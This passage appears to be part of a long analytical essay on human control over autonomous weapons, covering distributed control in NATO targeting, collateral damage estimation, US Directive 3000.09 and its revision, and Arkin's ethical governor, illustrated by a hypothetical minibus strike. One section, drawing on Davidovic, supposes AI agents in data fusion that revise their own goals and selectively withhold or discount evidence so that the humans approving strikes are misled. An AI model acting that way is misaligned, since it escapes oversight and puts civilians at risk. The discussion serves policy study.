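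### A bomb dropped through cloud

Ekelhof follows a single strike through the execution steps in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post for the ICRC's blog. She put together the case, an illustration of a routine mission, mainly from interviews. A pilot takes off in an F-16 at night to bomb a military compound, in heavy rain and with cloud covering most or all of the sky. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation.

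Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact point to hit, a weather forecast and a recommendation of which weapons to use. The pilot also receives an estimate of collateral harm. In this case the risk is low, as long as the pilot follows the precautions planners have already chosen.

Finding the target is then mostly navigation, because the aircraft already holds the coordinates. The pilot would normally confirm the target's identity in the next step, but cannot see it through the cloud and so relies on the checks made at headquarters. Tracking takes little effort because the compound does not move. Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already settled the legal and collateral damage questions that belong to the "target" step. Since the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking headquarters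 again.

When the F-16 comes within range, a computer calculates the best moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, an action aircrew call "pickling". The bomb then guides itself. Afterwards the pilot can often report little more than a hit, and other people have to assess the damage. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful, and has probably never seen the place or anyone near it.

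Pilots sent after targets that appear during a mission may know even less. Ekelhof reports that they can receive only the information they need to strike effectively, sometimes without learning what kind of target they are attacking or why.

Article 36, the organisation that popularised "meaningful human control", says a person does not exercise such control by "simply pressing a 'fire' button" on a computer's cue without understanding the situation. By that standard, the F-16 pilot may have no meaningful control, despite flying the aircraft and releasing the bomb. Ekelhof also sees a case for the opposite answer, because a well-briefed pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it, so pressing the switch could count as an informed decision.

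### Distributed control

Ekelhof would ask how the military organisation can ensure human control over the critical decisions in targeting, rather than whether the pilot controls the weapon, which she thinks may be the wrong question. She calls this *distributed control* and describes it as "spread across a range of individuals (and sometimes technologies)" in different phases of the targeting cycle. On this account, the intelligence officer who identified the compound, the lawyer who reviewed the attack and the commander who approved it all exercised some of the control that people expect the pilot to have.

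Ekelhof developed the argument the following year in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She contends that "meaningful human control" is of little use as an abstract phrase, and that military practice reveals other, possibly better, ways to describe what people do. In the blog post, however, she allows that the phrase could still mark the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, provided that governments apply it to the whole process.

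Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a strike that kills six noncombatants, and argues that a debate confined to the operator's control would overlook the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorised its use there. Early proponents of meaningful human control may also have taken a broader view than Ekelhof suggests. In an account published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of them recalls that they had already described control as something that processes and doctrine uphold over time, beyond any single engagement.

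The F-16 case, like the artillery fire that Shany and Shereshevsky discuss, is awkward for people who want the operator to judge each attack. They could stay consistent by asking for stricter rules on bombing through cloud.

The pilot's small role in the F-16 case shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the person who selects the target, but it doesn't show that an attack is under human control when nobody has selected the target. In the F-16 case, people examined and approved the compound as a particular target. With an autonomous weapon that searches an area, people may approve only a type of object, such as a missile launcher, and the weapon's software then selects the individual launcher.

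### Strategic, operational and tactical decisions

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) drew the process as an iceberg in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The use of a weapon is the visible tip, and the decisions that led to it are below the waterline. The diagram shows the legal duties beside each decision. UNIDIR also published it in Spanish as *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023).

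At the strategic level, leaders set the campaign's aims, the types of target and the rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law but never more permissive. They also set a casualty threshold, the number of civilian casualties above which an operation needs special permission from higher authority. UNIDIR warns in its diagram against confusing this threshold with proportionality. The threshold determines who must approve an attack, and an attack below it can still be excessive.

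Operational-level staff turn the strategy into specific targets, estimate the collateral harm and take the results to a commander for approval. At the tactical level, planners study civilians' patterns of life, the timing of the attack, how far fragments will fly and whether something nearby might explode. They also plan for unexpected events, such as a loss of communications, and may have to reconsider whether the attack would still be lawful.

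Under the framework, forces that notice a change while tracking a target may have to reassess the attack's legality, and in the engage step they may have to suspend or cancel the attack. The framework does not specify who reassesses when a weapon is tracking the target with no person watching.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that most states want human control to mean more than the ability to abort an attack at the last moment. There is good reason for this, because an operator with an abort button cannot correct a faulty intelligence report from the week before or choose a smaller bomb. Their framework leaves out self-defence and sudden contact between enemy forces. Ekelhof also excludes defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, because there is no time for an elaborate targeting process when a missile is approaching. The view is therefore about planned attacks and is less useful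 when forces have to react at once.

### The minibus after the last decision

In the minibus case, headquarters may know much more than the operator about *p*, the chance that the launcher fires before another weapon can reach it. Suppose, as a further invented detail, that another aircraft can arrive within ten minutes and that the crew usually needs half an hour to prepare a salvo. The staff might then put *p* at 0.1, instead of between 0.2 and 0.7. The expected deaths would be 1.2 for breaking off and 5 for striking, so the two options would no longer be close on that measure.

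The law article *Proportionality in Military Force* argues that low-ranking soldiers generally lack the time and the knowledge of the larger attack to assess proportionality fully, which is a reason to rely on headquarters. The lawyers who would leave the decision about the river bridges to the planners make the same argument.

The case also exposes a weakness in this view. Every decision before launch may have been sound. The commander had good reason to attack the launcher, the estimate of at most one civilian death was reasonable, and the lawyers were right to approve. But those decisions were based on an open road. Once the minibus stopped, the attack would kill an expected five people, and nobody had judged whether that was acceptable, even if all the earlier decisions are taken together.

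Ekelhof could answer that the targeting cycle continues after launch, since its steps include tracking and engaging. A person who carries out those steps with a live picture can respond to the minibus. But the decision then depends for twenty seconds on one operator, whose role distributed control had made less central. Headquarters could help by giving the operator its estimate of *p* beforehand. Alternatively, planners could decide in advance what the weapon should do if civilians appear, and software would carry out their instruction. Distributed control allows either arrangement, so it does not settle which one a military should choose.

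Ordinary bombs have the same weakness to a smaller degree. If a civilian vehicle reaches the compound while the F-16's bomb is falling, the pilot cannot see it. With autonomous weapons, more time can pass between launch and impact. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Ingvild Bode, who studies how military practice shapes international norms, reports that a selection of anti-personnel loitering munitions could stay in the air for fifteen minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

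A longer flight can make civilians much more likely to arrive before the strike. Suppose that vehicles carrying civilians stop at a place at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one stops there within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2). This is about 0.4 per cent for a bomb that falls for thirty seconds, 12 per cent for a weapon that people last checked fifteen minutes ago, and 95 per cent for one they last checked six hours ago. Some of the vehicles would have left before the strike, but the planners could no longer assume that the place was empty.

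The full cycle may also be too slow for a mobile launcher. Forces attack such targets through "dynamic" targeting, which compresses largely the same steps into much less time. Ekelhof's article is mainly about the slower, deliberate kind. She thinks most of it also applies to dynamic targeting, but she leaves aside the separate issues that she says autonomous technology raises there. Those issues matter a great deal in the minibus case, because a compressed cycle gives the staff less time to estimate *p* or to plan for civilians arriving.

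### Whether present practice is good enough

Ekelhof describes military practice, but critics can reply that the practice may be wrong. Bode argues that decades of practice have quietly lowered the standard of human control. Since the 1960s, designers of air-defence systems have automated more and more tasks, leaving operators as supervisors who may have only seconds to decide and may not understand what the system is doing. She finds that such problems contributed to air-defence failures, based on three civilian airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020 and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

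According to Bode, this lower standard grew out of many separate decisions about design and use rather than a deliberate choice, and governments now treat it as appropriate. She wants policymakers to make an explicit ethical choice about how much control people should have.

Her criticism would apply to a government that cited F-16 strikes as proof that autonomous weapons need no further safeguards. It also supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to the Dutch government, which had regarded control at the planning stage as enough. The Dutch government was one of the sponsors of Ekelhof's research.

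Ekelhof herself is more cautious, acknowledging that the process is complex and that people make mistakes in it. She also reports that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against the Islamic State group. When that happens, forces mostly react to events, which she compares to playing Whac-A-Mole. Anyone whose argument relies on careful work in phase two has to allow for wars in which too little of that work is done.

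There is also some evidence that the wider process matters for civilians. Ekelhof cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American institute, using operational data from US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft. Neglect of those other factors had increased the risk to civilians, even though some features of drones should have helped to protect them. This evidence is a better argument for distributed control than the fact that armed forces already practise it.

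Bode and Ekelhof disagree less than the objection suggests. Bode wants governments to specify what each group of people should achieve throughout a system's life, instead of looking only at the moment of use. She accepts that control is spread across the organisation, but denies that there is currently enough of it. In the minibus case, her proposal would mean naming the people who must notice late changes and saying what they should do about them.

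### Whether anyone weighs the whole

A second objection is that each person involved may judge part of the attack while nobody judges all of it. The F-16 pilot trusts the commander's approval. The commander trusts the collateral damage estimate and the intelligence behind it, and the analysts who supplied that intelligence may not know which weapon the unit will use. All of them can do their jobs properly and still contribute to an attack that none would have approved if they had known all the facts.

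Information can change its meaning as it passes from analysts to commanders. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, attributes some civilian casualties to decision-makers who misunderstood the intelligence or how certain it was. An analyst may report that a building is probably empty, and a commander may plan as if it were known to be empty.

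Whether more people make an attack safer depends on how they share the work. If five officers each supply a different fact, and each is right 95 times in 100, all five facts are correct in only about 77 attacks out of 100, assuming their errors are independent. If five officers instead check the same fact one after another, and each misses half of the errors that reach them, only about 3 errors in 100 get past all five. Ekelhof writes that a spread-out process allows more checks, but also that its complexity leads to mistakes. A military that relies on distributed control should therefore identify which of its stages are real checks and which only add another assumption.

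A reasonable reply to the objection is that, for a planned target, the joint force commander hears from the lawyers, the intelligence staff and the other advisers, and can weigh their findings together before approving the attack. An operator watching a camera feed does not see the whole either, as the uncertainty about *p* shows. But the reply covers only facts available when the commander approved the target. If the minibus arrives later, someone has to combine the new fact with the old ones, and the organisation must have appointed that person or written an instruction in advance. Spreading the work also makes it harder to say who is to blame when an attack goes wrong, a risk Ekelhof mentions.

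### AI agents in the earlier stages

Distributed control depends on people making judgments before launch, but software is taking over some of that work. Ekelhof anticipated this in 2018. Drones were recording so much video that analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the available data, and they spent 80 per cent of their time on routine tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. The US defence department had set up Project Maven to automate part of this work. Another American project was meant to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts whenever one changed from a harmless to a threatening posture. In the minibus case, such a program would help to determine *p*.

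Ekelhof thought such tools could improve human control by helping people understand the battlefield better. She also warned that software that selects which data people see, or labels someone a "combatant", could influence the choice of target as much as software inside a weapon. The use of such software has spread since then. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) notes that militaries now often use AI to help identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral harm.

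In these uses, people generally still decide what to ask the software and when to check its answers. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that AI agents change this. The "kill chain" is the series of steps that leads to an attack. The agents she describes are large language models connected to sensors, databases and other tools. They can plan a task, carry it out in steps and adjust the plan along the way. Her main example is data fusion, which merges reports from drones, satellites, intercepted messages and people on the ground into a single picture.

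She identifies four features that make agents useful for this work and also weaken human judgment. The first is initiative. An agent can send another drone to check an uncertain finding, and it decides when to consult a person. The second is the interpretation of ambiguous reports and instructions. The third is goal-directed behaviour. If a commander orders the agent to maintain air superiority over an area, it breaks this down into smaller goals that it can reorder or replace as things change. The fourth is memory. If shade from trees altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle in the past, the agent may accept a less certain match the next time.

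Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgment must help explain why an attack turned out as it did. She thinks data fusion often explains why forces hit one target rather than another. She concludes that if an agent makes the important choices during data fusion, human judgment at that stage no longer has any real effect.

One possible reply is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not make every decision, but thinks these choices are too remote, because the agent keeps revising its goals and learning from new observations. Another is that someone could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so the supervisor would need another AI system and would be judging that system's reports instead of the battlefield.

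The reply closest to Ekelhof's view is that a person still approves the target at the end. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor files the charge, but an innocent person was charged because of how the officer selected the evidence.

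The comparison also applies to present practice, because human analysts already decide what a commander sees. Ekelhof can count their choices as human control because they are people with training and duties of their own, but this reasoning doesn't extend to an agent making the same choices, even though her definition of distributed control allows for "technologies". If the estimate that intelligence accounts for 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is even roughly right, agents could take over much of the judgment her view relies on without any change to the official process.

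In the minibus case, an agent might receive one report that the launcher's crew is preparing to fire and another that the missiles are not ready. If it discounts the second report and gives headquarters a *p* of 0.6, an operator who compares expected deaths will favour striking. If the staff had seen both reports, they might have put *p* at 0.3, and breaking off would have looked better. A person would have made the final decision in either case, but the agent's handling of one report would have determined the outcome.

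Davidovic argues from how AI agents work, without records of their performance in war. She acknowledges that it is unclear how much armed forces use them for data fusion. She finds no public evidence, for example, that Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, has a language model at its centre. However, in January 2026 the US defence department published a strategy that calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for technology that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

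Davidovic's conclusion may also be too broad. Even when an agent merges the sensor data, people still decide why the war is being fought and which kinds of target are permissible, and those decisions help to explain a strike. Davidovic replies that agents would interpret the commander's intentions as well as the data, so even these decisions could be altered before they reach the battlefield. It remains unclear how much alteration is too much, and she calls the acceptable distance between human judgment and its outcome one of the most important questions in the debate.

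She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. Her recommendations include better testing, limits on how remote human judgment may become, and guardrails that the language model does not interpret. The commander's limit of one civilian near the launcher could be such a guardrail. An agent might misjudge *p* or overlook a report, but if engineers prevented the agent from changing the limit, the number would still be the one the commander chose.

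## The view that commanders should judge before launch

Some officers and lawyers would make a fixed limit of this kind the main form of human control. They think the commander should make the ethical judgment before launch, because a commander can study the weapon, the area and the civilians likely to be there, with a staff to consult and perhaps hours to think, while an operator may have only a few seconds and poor information. On this view, the launched weapon only carries out a decision that a person has already made. United States policy allows this arrangement, and Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues for it in detail.

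### The last decision a person can make

Roorda, like Ekelhof, works from the NATO targeting cycle. Ekelhof finds control spread over the whole cycle, while Roorda concentrates on the decision at which control ends. Every attack reaches a point after which nobody can influence its direct violent effects. For a sniper, it comes when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that can be reprogrammed in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a weapon that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, even though the weapon may not fire until much later. Roorda wants critics to scrutinize most closely the person who lets an attack pass this point.

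That person must judge whether the effects will stay within the law and the orders for the operation. According to Roorda, the judgment depends on knowing at least five things:

- the situation at the time of the decision
- how the weapon is likely to perform
- how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the orders require

A decision-maker who remains unconvinced should postpone the attack and go on planning, or cancel it.

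Roorda therefore argues that a weapon does not itself have to distinguish soldiers from civilians or assess proportionality. The law requires attacks to comply with these rules, and people can meet that requirement by choosing where and when to use a weapon. A missile that cannot tell a tank from a bus might be acceptable in a stretch of desert that contains only tanks. Roorda calls the debate about whether robots will ever be able to make these assessments "both speculative and irrelevant".

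He is right about the desert, but his approach handles the duty to cancel an attack less well. That duty applies when new facts become apparent, but nobody can act on them after the point of no return. Armed forces can also partly choose when that point comes. In the minibus case, the operator makes the last decision seconds before impact if the weapon has a radio link; otherwise, the commander makes it at launch. Roorda's test identifies who has to judge once a military has chosen a weapon, but it does not show that choosing the weapon without the link was acceptable.

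### What planners can do that operators cannot

Some decisions that spare civilians can only be made before launch. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, gives an example from his time commanding the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi troops had deliberately put air-defence weapons near sites that the law of war protects. Deptula had his aircraft attack the weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do damage only by impact. He writes that explosive weapons could not lawfully have done the job. An operator who noticed a protected building twenty seconds before impact could have called off the attack, but could not have switched to an inert bomb.

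Deptula mainly argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can reduce civilian harm. He does not argue for making the ethical judgment at any particular time, but two of his points support having commanders make it before launch. First, he thinks people can write a weapon's rules in advance to reflect the law, and can build in as much human oversight as they consider appropriate. Second, he observes that time pressure, lack of sleep, stress and hunger distort human decisions. He recommends software because it has none of these problems, but they are also a reason to prefer a decision that a rested staff makes hours ahead to one that an operator makes in the last seconds.

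His essay has no figures comparing the two, and he sometimes argues too quickly. For example, he says that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because by definition they "can select targets", but a weapon can select targets badly.

Planning can also be rushed. Roorda notes that NATO's doctrine gives mobile rocket launchers as a possible example of "time-sensitive targets", which forces must attack at once because they are dangerous or will soon be gone. A commander who learns of such a launcher at night may be as tired and hurried as the operator. The commander could avoid this by writing a rule for all launchers of that type weeks earlier, but would not know then what traffic would be on the road near a particular launcher. Judging earlier allows more time for thought, but usually with less knowledge of the place where the weapon will strike.

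### Collateral damage estimation

Before launch, commanders rely on a forecast of civilian harm. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01), an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the American method for producing one, called collateral damage estimation. The 2009 version is public. The Joint Staff revised it in 2012 and again later, so current practice may differ from the outline here.

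The method has five levels, and analysts go on to the next only if a risk to civilians remains. At the first, they confirm what the target is and check for homes, schools and other civilian objects within reach of the weapon's effects. At the second and third, they look for a weapon whose effects would not reach those objects, comparing broad classes first and then particular guided bombs. At the fourth, they consider refinements to the attack, such as a delayed fuse that makes the bomb burst below ground, and the protection that nearby buildings give the people inside. At the fifth, they estimate how many civilians the attack would still kill or injure.

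For this last step they use tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night. In simplified form,

expected casualties = people per square metre × area affected × share of those people whom the weapon would kill or injure.

A hypothetical workshop covers 200 square metres and holds one person per 100 square metres during working hours. If a weapon would kill or injure half of the people inside, the estimate is 0.01 × 200 × 0.5 = 1 casualty. At night, when nobody is at work, the estimate would be close to zero, which is one reason planners care so much about timing.

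The estimate also helps determine who may approve the attack. Under the 2009 method, the authorities set a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" for a particular operation. If the estimate is above that figure, the decision passes to a higher authority, which can be the defence secretary or the president. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told CBS in 2007 that the figure then was 30. Commanders did not have to ask the president or the defence secretary about attacks with lower estimates. Later operations have used much lower figures, and it is uncertain whether the current instruction keeps the cutoff in the same form.

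The method's forecast leaves out malfunctions, because it assumes that the weapon works. It also leaves out people whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict, and the 2009 text gives passing cars and pedestrians as examples. A minibus that stops beside a launcher falls within that exception. The estimate of one death in the minibus case could therefore be competent and still give the commander no information about how likely such an arrival was.

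### An approval limit of two deaths

Suppose also that the commander in the minibus case may approve attacks with up to two expected civilian deaths and must refer anything above that to a general. The commander approves the attack because the estimate is one. When the minibus stops beside the launcher, the estimate rises to five, which exceeds the commander's authority. The general has the authority to approve the attack but does not know about it and cannot be briefed in twenty seconds.

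Exceeding the limit does not by itself make the strike unlawful, but it means the person entitled to weigh those deaths has not done so. Breaking off the strike is the obvious default because it respects the division of authority, although the people in the town bear the risk if the launcher survives.

An approval limit also has no effect in flight unless someone turns it into an instruction the weapon can follow. Software can count people or vehicles more easily than it can estimate deaths, so the commander might replace the limit of two expected deaths with a cruder rule, such as breaking off when more than one civilian is near the launcher. Choosing that rule is itself a judgment, because a stricter rule spares more people near targets but lets more launchers escape.

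It is possible to work out roughly what the commander loses by fixing the answer in advance. Suppose that the chance *p* of the launcher firing first is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Its average is then 0.45, so a rule of always breaking off for the minibus leads to 12 × 0.45 = 5.4 expected deaths, and a rule of always striking leads to 5. Now imagine someone who knows *p* exactly and always picks the better option. In 43 per cent of cases *p* is below 5/12, and breaking off costs 3.7 lives on average. In the other 57 per cent, striking costs 5. The overall average is

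0.43 × 3.7 + 0.57 × 5 ≈ 4.4.

Perfect judgment at the last moment would therefore save about one life compared with the rule of breaking off. An operator who sees only the road learns nothing about *p*, and so would save no more lives on average than the rule. In a case like this, a person in the loop saves more lives on average than a well-chosen rule only if they learn something about the launcher that the commander did not know. This comparison assumes that the weapon reliably detects the minibus, and it leaves aside the moral reasons for wanting a person to decide.

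### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require anyone to approve each target.

The directive's more concrete rules fit the idea of judging before launch fairly well. A weapon must complete its attack within a period, area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.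 A commander's limit on civilians near the target could count as one of the "other" constraints, but the directive does not require a commander to set one.

The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. If the commander meant to accept one death and the weapon kills five, the strike may be an unintended engagement even though it destroys the right launcher. Developers have to reduce the risk of such events to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive says this does not mean minimizing the risk by never engaging targets, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

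New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on how specific its targets are. If an operator picks one particular launcher and the weapon is built to attack only targets chosen in this way, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review. If the weapon is to find any launcher of a given model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". Roorda makes the same distinction between "enemy vehicle X at location Y" and enemy vehicles of a certain type. A commander who approves an attack on a type of vehicle has judged a rule for selecting targets, and may not know which vehicle the weapon will hit.

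Some supervised defences, such as those that protect bases and ships from incoming attacks, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had granted waivers. Reviewers judge a weapon's design and the plans for using it, but they do not consider the people near a given target.

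The directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what the phrase means or who decides. Some flexibility makes sense because weapons and settings differ, but the phrase is as vague as the wording of the Geneva draft. In the minibus case, either the commander's limit or an operator with a live link could satisfy the directive.

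In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's 2023 text does not require a human in the loop. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch, which is a looser sense of the term than usual.

### The overdue revision and the defence bill

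The American rules may be about to change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. By early December there was no reliable public report of a new version. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without announcing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

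The memorandum gives some hints about the revised directive. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the revised directive applied that definition to each weapon in flight, it would favour a live link to an operator. But the armed forces could also read it as a duty to study the results of past attacks and correct the software, which would not protect the people in the minibus.

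The memorandum also seeks to prevent companies from disabling an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would leave decisions about a weapon's limits to the government and its commanders rather than to suppliers. Suppliers' control over such limits had come into dispute earlier in the year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures.

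Opinions differ on how much the directive needs to change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could help by writing the central role of human judgment into law.

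The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something close to this on 10 June, in its draft of the defence bill for 2027. As Liang describes it, the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the directive uses but does not define. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

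These provisions would require more than judgment before launch. A weapon that had the commander's limit in its software but gave no one a way to intervene would probably not comply with them, though it might comply with the directive. NOTUS points out that the Senate text does not specify what human judgment over an attack would involve. The draft would also give important testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

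The House committee's version, approved five days earlier, was less demanding. It told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but left more of the detail to the department. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December. That version may have changed or dropped the Senate committee's provisions, which were proposals in a June draft.

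### Whether commanders will know the weapon

A limit on a weapon is of little use if the commander misunderstands how the weapon will behave within it. Roorda observes that a more sophisticated weapon can operate lawfully in more complicated places, but its commander may find it harder to predict and may therefore restrict it more. A simple weapon with a short list of targets could be easier to use responsibly than one that runs on millions of lines of code.

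Testing is supposed to give commanders the knowledge they need, but there are signs that it will not always do so. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool for the Pentagon. Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

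Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a separate memo, not from Directive 3000.09. The answers about monitoring are still a concern for anyone who wants commanders to judge in advance, because if nobody tracks how a weapon performs in the field, the next commander will set limits based on test results that may no longer be accurate.

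### When an approval goes stale

The most serious difficulty for judgment before launch is that the facts behind an approval may change before the weapon arrives. Some may already be out of date when the commander approves the strike, as they reportedly were when American forces struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Others, like the traffic on the road, change afterwards. The military advantage can also change. If the launcher fires all its missiles while the weapon is on its way, destroying the launcher is worth much less, and even the one death that the commander accepted could be excessive. A limit on the number of civilians nearby would not stop the strike in that case.

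Roorda says a commander must consider possible changes in the situation, though he does not discuss the minibus problem itself, and he offers many ways to reduce such changes. Commanders can shrink the area, shorten the time between the decision and the effect, name more specific targets, or operate only where there are few civilians and intelligence is good. They can give advance warning or set up a perimeter to keep people out. They can also avoid types of target that resemble civilian objects in the same area.

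Time limits show how well this can work. Suppose again that vehicles carrying civilians stop beside the launcher at random, once every two hours on average. A strike is expected to kill one civilian if none has stopped and five if one like the minibus has. If *q* is the chance that a vehicle has stopped since the last check, and the calculation ignores second arrivals and departures, the expected number of deaths is

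(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 5 = 1 + 4*q*.

This reaches the approval limit of two when *q* is 0.25. Since *q* = 1 − e^(−*t*/2) after *t* hours, that happens at *t* = −2 ln 0.75, or about 35 minutes. A commander who allowed for arrivals could approve the attack only if the weapon had to strike or give up within 35 minutes of the last look at the road. The standard estimate omits these arrivals, but commanders can include them if they have a rough idea of the traffic.

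An average of two deaths does not lessen the danger to the people in a particular vehicle. At the 35-minute mark, there is still a one in four chance that a minibus is there, and the strike would then kill an expected five people. A much tighter limit would reduce the danger, since the chance at five minutes is about 4 per cent. But a weapon with only five minutes to search will often fail to find a launcher that hides under trees between salvos, and the launcher's crew may then fire on the town. Roorda would tell an unconvinced commander to wait or cancel, which is good advice when delay is harmless. But when harm is unavoidable in the strict sense, tighter limits reduce deaths near the launcher partly by leaving more people in the town at risk.

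The enemy can also exploit fixed limits. An army that learns that the weapon turns away whenever it detects more than one civilian can park a bus carrying civilians beside every launcher. Using civilians as shields is a war crime, but the Iraqi troops who put their air defences beside protected sites in Deptula's account were counting on similar restraint. Deptula could respond with a different bomb because he could still change the plan. After launch, a commander can't change the attack without a link to the weapon. Loosening the limit for the next attack puts genuine passers-by at greater risk.

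Some limits are also harder for the weapon to obey than others. To obey a limit on time or area, it needs a clock and reliable navigation. To obey a limit of one civilian near the launcher, it has to recognise that the vehicle on the road is a minibus, that there are people inside, and that they are probably not soldiers. The commander can decide in advance how many deaths to accept, but has to rely on the weapon to detect a change in the number of civilians at risk.

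## The view that the machine could weigh the harm itself

If a weapon must already recognise the minibus and count the people inside, engineers could also have its software judge whether destroying the launcher is worth their deaths. Unlike a fixed limit, such software could treat a launcher about to fire on a town differently from one with no missiles left, and could do so when no person is able to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

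Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the fullest design of this kind in the late 2000s. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, he had a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office, far less than his earlier defence grants, and he said he got little or no feedback from the Pentagon on such projects. He and his colleagues demonstrated the software in simulation. It followed hand-written logical rules, and they kept machine learning out of its ethical parts, except for changes that people could inspect between missions.

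### Arkin's reasons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives several reasons for thinking robots could behave better in war than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no anger or fear, and can combine more sources of information in the time available. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a probable factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

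He also relies on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations where they did not know how to respond. These figures are a good reason to worry about soldiers at checkpoints and in house searches, but they are much weaker evidence of how well an officer weighs expected deaths against the value of a target.

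### How the ethical governor works

Arkin named the central part of his design the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

The governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification has a measure of certainty, and the weapon may attack only if that measure passes a threshold people set before the mission.

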